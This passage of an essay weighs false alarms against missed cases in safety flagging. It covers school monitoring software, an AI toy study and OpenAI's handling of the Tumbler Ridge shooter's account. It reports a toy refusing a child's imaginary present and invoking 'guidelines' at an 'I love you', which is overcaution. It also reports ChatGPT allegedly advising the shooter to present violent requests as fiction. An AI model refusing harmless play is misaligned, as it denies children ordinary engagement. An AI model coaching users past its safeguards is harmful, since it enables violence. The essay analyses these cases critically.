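The conclusion about the police is less certain. If someone thinks missing a real case is ten times as bad as a needless visit, their threshold is also 9%, and the same flag would justify sending officers. The user in the earlier example who wanted a farewell letter had a 17% chance of being in danger, which is almost exactly the threshold for someone who thinks a missed case is five times as bad. A small change to any of the invented numbers would reverse the decision, so a company shouldn't make it by formula. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to show a banner, because the answer stays the same across a wide range of plausible ratios.

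Some clinicians have published a ranking of the two mistakes for cases where the chatbot only replies. The scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested rates seeing a risk where there is none as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", and failing to recognise a possible risk as "high potential for harm". The guide doesn't cover police visits or messages to relatives, so its ranking can't justify either.

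### Alerts from school computers

American schools have used automated monitoring for years, and their experience shows how much harm a false alarm can do. Software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Such systems cover nearly half of American schoolchildren, according to an estimate quoted by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is suing a school district for information about its monitoring.

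*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts that the monitoring software Gaggle sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. The analysis gives no separate figure for stories or poems, so it doesn't show how often the software mistook fiction for danger. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The software also flagged a photography class's pictures for nudity and deleted them, so students had to use their own backups to show that it was wrong.

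More than a third of the alerts did concern something officials took seriously, a much better rate than one in eight. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But the analysis can't show how many students in danger the software missed, and the companies that sell such software don't publish their false-alarm rates.

In Lawrence, a false alarm usually led to an awkward conversation, but one in Tennessee had much more serious consequences. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl was chatting with classmates who had been teasing her about her complexion and calling her Mexican. She replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. The monitoring software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell without being able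 to speak to them. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

Her mother blames software that picks up words without context. But a person who read the whole chat might also have had to call the police, because Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. Such a law requires a report even when danger is very unlikely. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". If the same flag had led to a talk with a teacher instead of a police report, it would have been a minor false alarm.

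A correct flag can also lead to a harmful response. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Lurye doesn't report how many of the 72 were in danger, and hospitalisation may have saved some lives. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

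Monitoring puts students' privacy at risk even when every alert is correct. Newsday describes how reporters investigating school surveillance accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with the link could have read. A teenager who writes a sad poem on a school laptop faces some of that risk whether or not the software flags the poem.

### A toy that wouldn't open an imaginary present

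A machine that can only talk can do less harm, but its mistakes can still matter to a small child. In 2026 researchers at the University of Cambridge's Faculty of Education published a study of conversational toys that use generative AI. They filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with a soft toy called Gabbo, then interviewed each child and a parent. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* gives three examples of what went wrong.

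| What the child did | How the toy replied | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| A three-year-old offered it an imaginary present | It said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject | A game |
| A five-year-old said "I love you" | It gave a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided" | A friendly reply, and perhaps some of the child's confidence |
| A three-year-old said "I'm sad" | It misheard, called itself a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun | Comfort |

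The toy took the imaginary gift literally, as a chatbot does when it treats a line of fiction as a statement about the user. The reminder about guidelines looks like a false alarm, because the toy responded to an affectionate remark as if the child might be breaking a rule. The university does not explain what caused the reminder.

The toy missed the sad child's disclosure because it misheard the words, not because it mistook them for play. The harm from such a mistake depends largely on who else is listening. A parent in the room could ask what was wrong. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither. The report recommends keeping such toys in shared family spaces, which would make their mistakes less harmful, though no less frequent.

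The researchers kept the study small to observe play in detail, so it can't show how often AI toys make these mistakes. But it suggests that a child can need both kinds of reply from the same toy, since three-year-olds offer imaginary presents and are also sometimes sad.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed an education assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier and had not told the police.

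In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers examined it. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company said its systems were looking for "furtherance of violent activities". The Decoder, summarising a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police. The company decided that the case did not meet its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

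It is unclear how closely the flagged messages resembled fiction. "Scenarios" could describe a plan, a fantasy or the outline of a thriller, and OpenAI has not published the conversations. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that the company had banned the shooter's account for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall. It also reported that she later used a second account, and that ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction, much as Adam Raine's parents allege it did with their son. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the magazine's report is accurate, the messages that led to the ban named a real place, and the fictional framing came later.

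Outsiders may eventually be able to check. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

The province has also sued OpenAI and Altman. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and the company's leaders did not act. More than 30 victims' families and survivors have brought their own cases. According to the province's complaint, Altman apologised and said he deeply regretted that the company had not contacted the police. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

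### Would a report to the police have been justified?

Whether OpenAI should report every such account depends partly on how many similar accounts it bans each year and how many of their owners go on to hurt anyone. Suppose it bans 1,000, and one owner later carries out an attack. Reporting all of them would mean 999 needless reports, and the threshold rule would favour doing so only if preventing the attack outweighed the harm of those 999 reports. Many people would think that saving eight lives justified them, especially if a report only led an officer to compare the messages with what the police already knew. Far fewer would agree if each report led to an armed visit.

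The calculation also assumes that a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times because of the attacker's mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. The messages might have changed how police saw the danger, or police might simply have filed them. American prosecutors, who have charged a man with conspiring with the attacker, allege that the two discussed preparations from November 2025, five months after the ban, so there may not yet have been a plan for the school in June.

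This makes "imminent" a questionable part of the standard. The threshold rule depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and timing matters mainly because a company that waits may get better evidence. OpenAI gave up that chance when it banned the account, unless its systems recognised the attacker when she returned, and they didn't. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company found her second account only after her name became public (O'Leary, 2026).

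In the same letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and no longer required a stated target, means and time. Under the new criteria, it would report the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

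Looser criteria will flag more planned attacks but also more fiction. A novelist who writes several chapters about a shooting may never mention a date or a weapon of their own, so dropping the requirement for those details removes one way to tell them from someone with a plan. Reviewers can still look for other signs of real planning, and OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

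### OpenAI's range of responses

OpenAI has options between ignoring a message and calling the police. Its responses differ in who learns about the conversation and how easily the company can undo a mistake.

| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who decides | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply or helpline message | Signs of distress | Software | A brief interruption |
| Ban | A serious breach of its rules, such as planning violence | Trained reviewers, once software has flagged the account | The user loses the account, but can appeal |
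| Notice to a parent | Possible acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to the parent's | Software, then trained reviewers | A frightened parent and a teenager who may stop confiding |
| Notice to a trusted contact | A serious concern about self-harm in an adult who has nominated someone | Software, then trained reviewers | A frightened friend and an awkward conversation |
| Report to the police | An imminent and credible risk to other people | Reviewers, with experts for difficult cases | Possibly a search, an arrest or an armed visit |

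The order roughly follows the threshold rule, because OpenAI asks for more evidence before a response that would do more harm if wrong. According to OpenAI, staff investigate a case in depth and assess the risk using structured criteria before a police report, and only a limited subset of cases reaches this investigation.

OpenAI has treated self-harm differently from violence towards others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes a statement that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy. OpenAI seems more willing to share information when the user is a teenager. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions sharing the information that "parents or emergency responders" need to protect a teenager.

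Treating self-harm and violence differently is defensible. Someone in despair can often accept or refuse help, and fear of the police might stop them from mentioning their despair. The potential victims of an attack don't know about the conversation and can't protect themselves.

Malicious users could also exploit a company's reports to the police. Futurism suggests that somebody could pose as another person, make violent threats to ChatGPT and get the police to raid that person's home. Even if a classifier correctly labeled the messages as threats, the report could still send officers to an innocent person. Before it makes a report, a company therefore needs evidence of who is typing and whether they mean it.

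### What human review can add

Human reviewers can make a stronger response reasonable by removing false alarms. In the example of a million users, suppose reviewers read all 11,410 flagged conversations, confirm 90% of the real cases and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. About 1,280 real cases and 1,000 false alarms would remain, so a confirmed case would have a 56% chance of being real, above the 17% threshold for a police visit in the example. But the reviewers would also dismiss about 140 people who were at risk.

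This is optimistic, because reviewers and the classifier can make the same mistake. A convincing monologue by a despairing fictional sailor might mislead both. Review works best when the reviewer has evidence the classifier didn't have, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's behaviour over time.

Having people review every flag would also require a large staff. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate as roughly 1.2 million users a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. At the rate in the example, the classifier would flag about nine million of them every week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers. In practice, a company has to filter the flags again with software and send only the most worrying to people. Each extra filter removes false alarms but can also discard real cases, and it is likely to discard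 an ambiguous line from a story.

### The missing error rates

No public figures show how often OpenAI's reviewers are right. OpenAI published its October 2025 estimate without error rates for the system that produced it. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Those counts don't show how often OpenAI itself contacted the police or what the police then found. California's annual reports won't count false alarms either.

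The Tumbler Ridge case has increased the pressure to publish more. The legal scholar Michael Geist argues that companies should be more open about how they handle such cases, rather than report more of them to the police (Geist (2026), *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). In the letter, O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

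Useful figures would include the number of conversations reviewers examined, the share they dismissed, the number of notices and police reports, and the number of bans OpenAI reversed on appeal. To estimate missed cases, the company would also need to check a random sample of conversations its software had not flagged, much as clinicians did in the audit of Ash.

Even good records would leave some doubt. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, the report may have been a false alarm, or the visit may have prevented the attack. A parent who receives a notice and talks to their child may never know what would have happened otherwise.

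Reviewing old cases could avoid part of this problem, because nobody intervened in most of them. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under its new standard and pass any that met it to the police. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this. If it did this review and published the totals, outsiders could see how many past users it would have reported under the new standard, and the police could check how many of those users had since harmed anyone. That would give the first real estimate of how many needless reports the company would make for each attack it might prevent.
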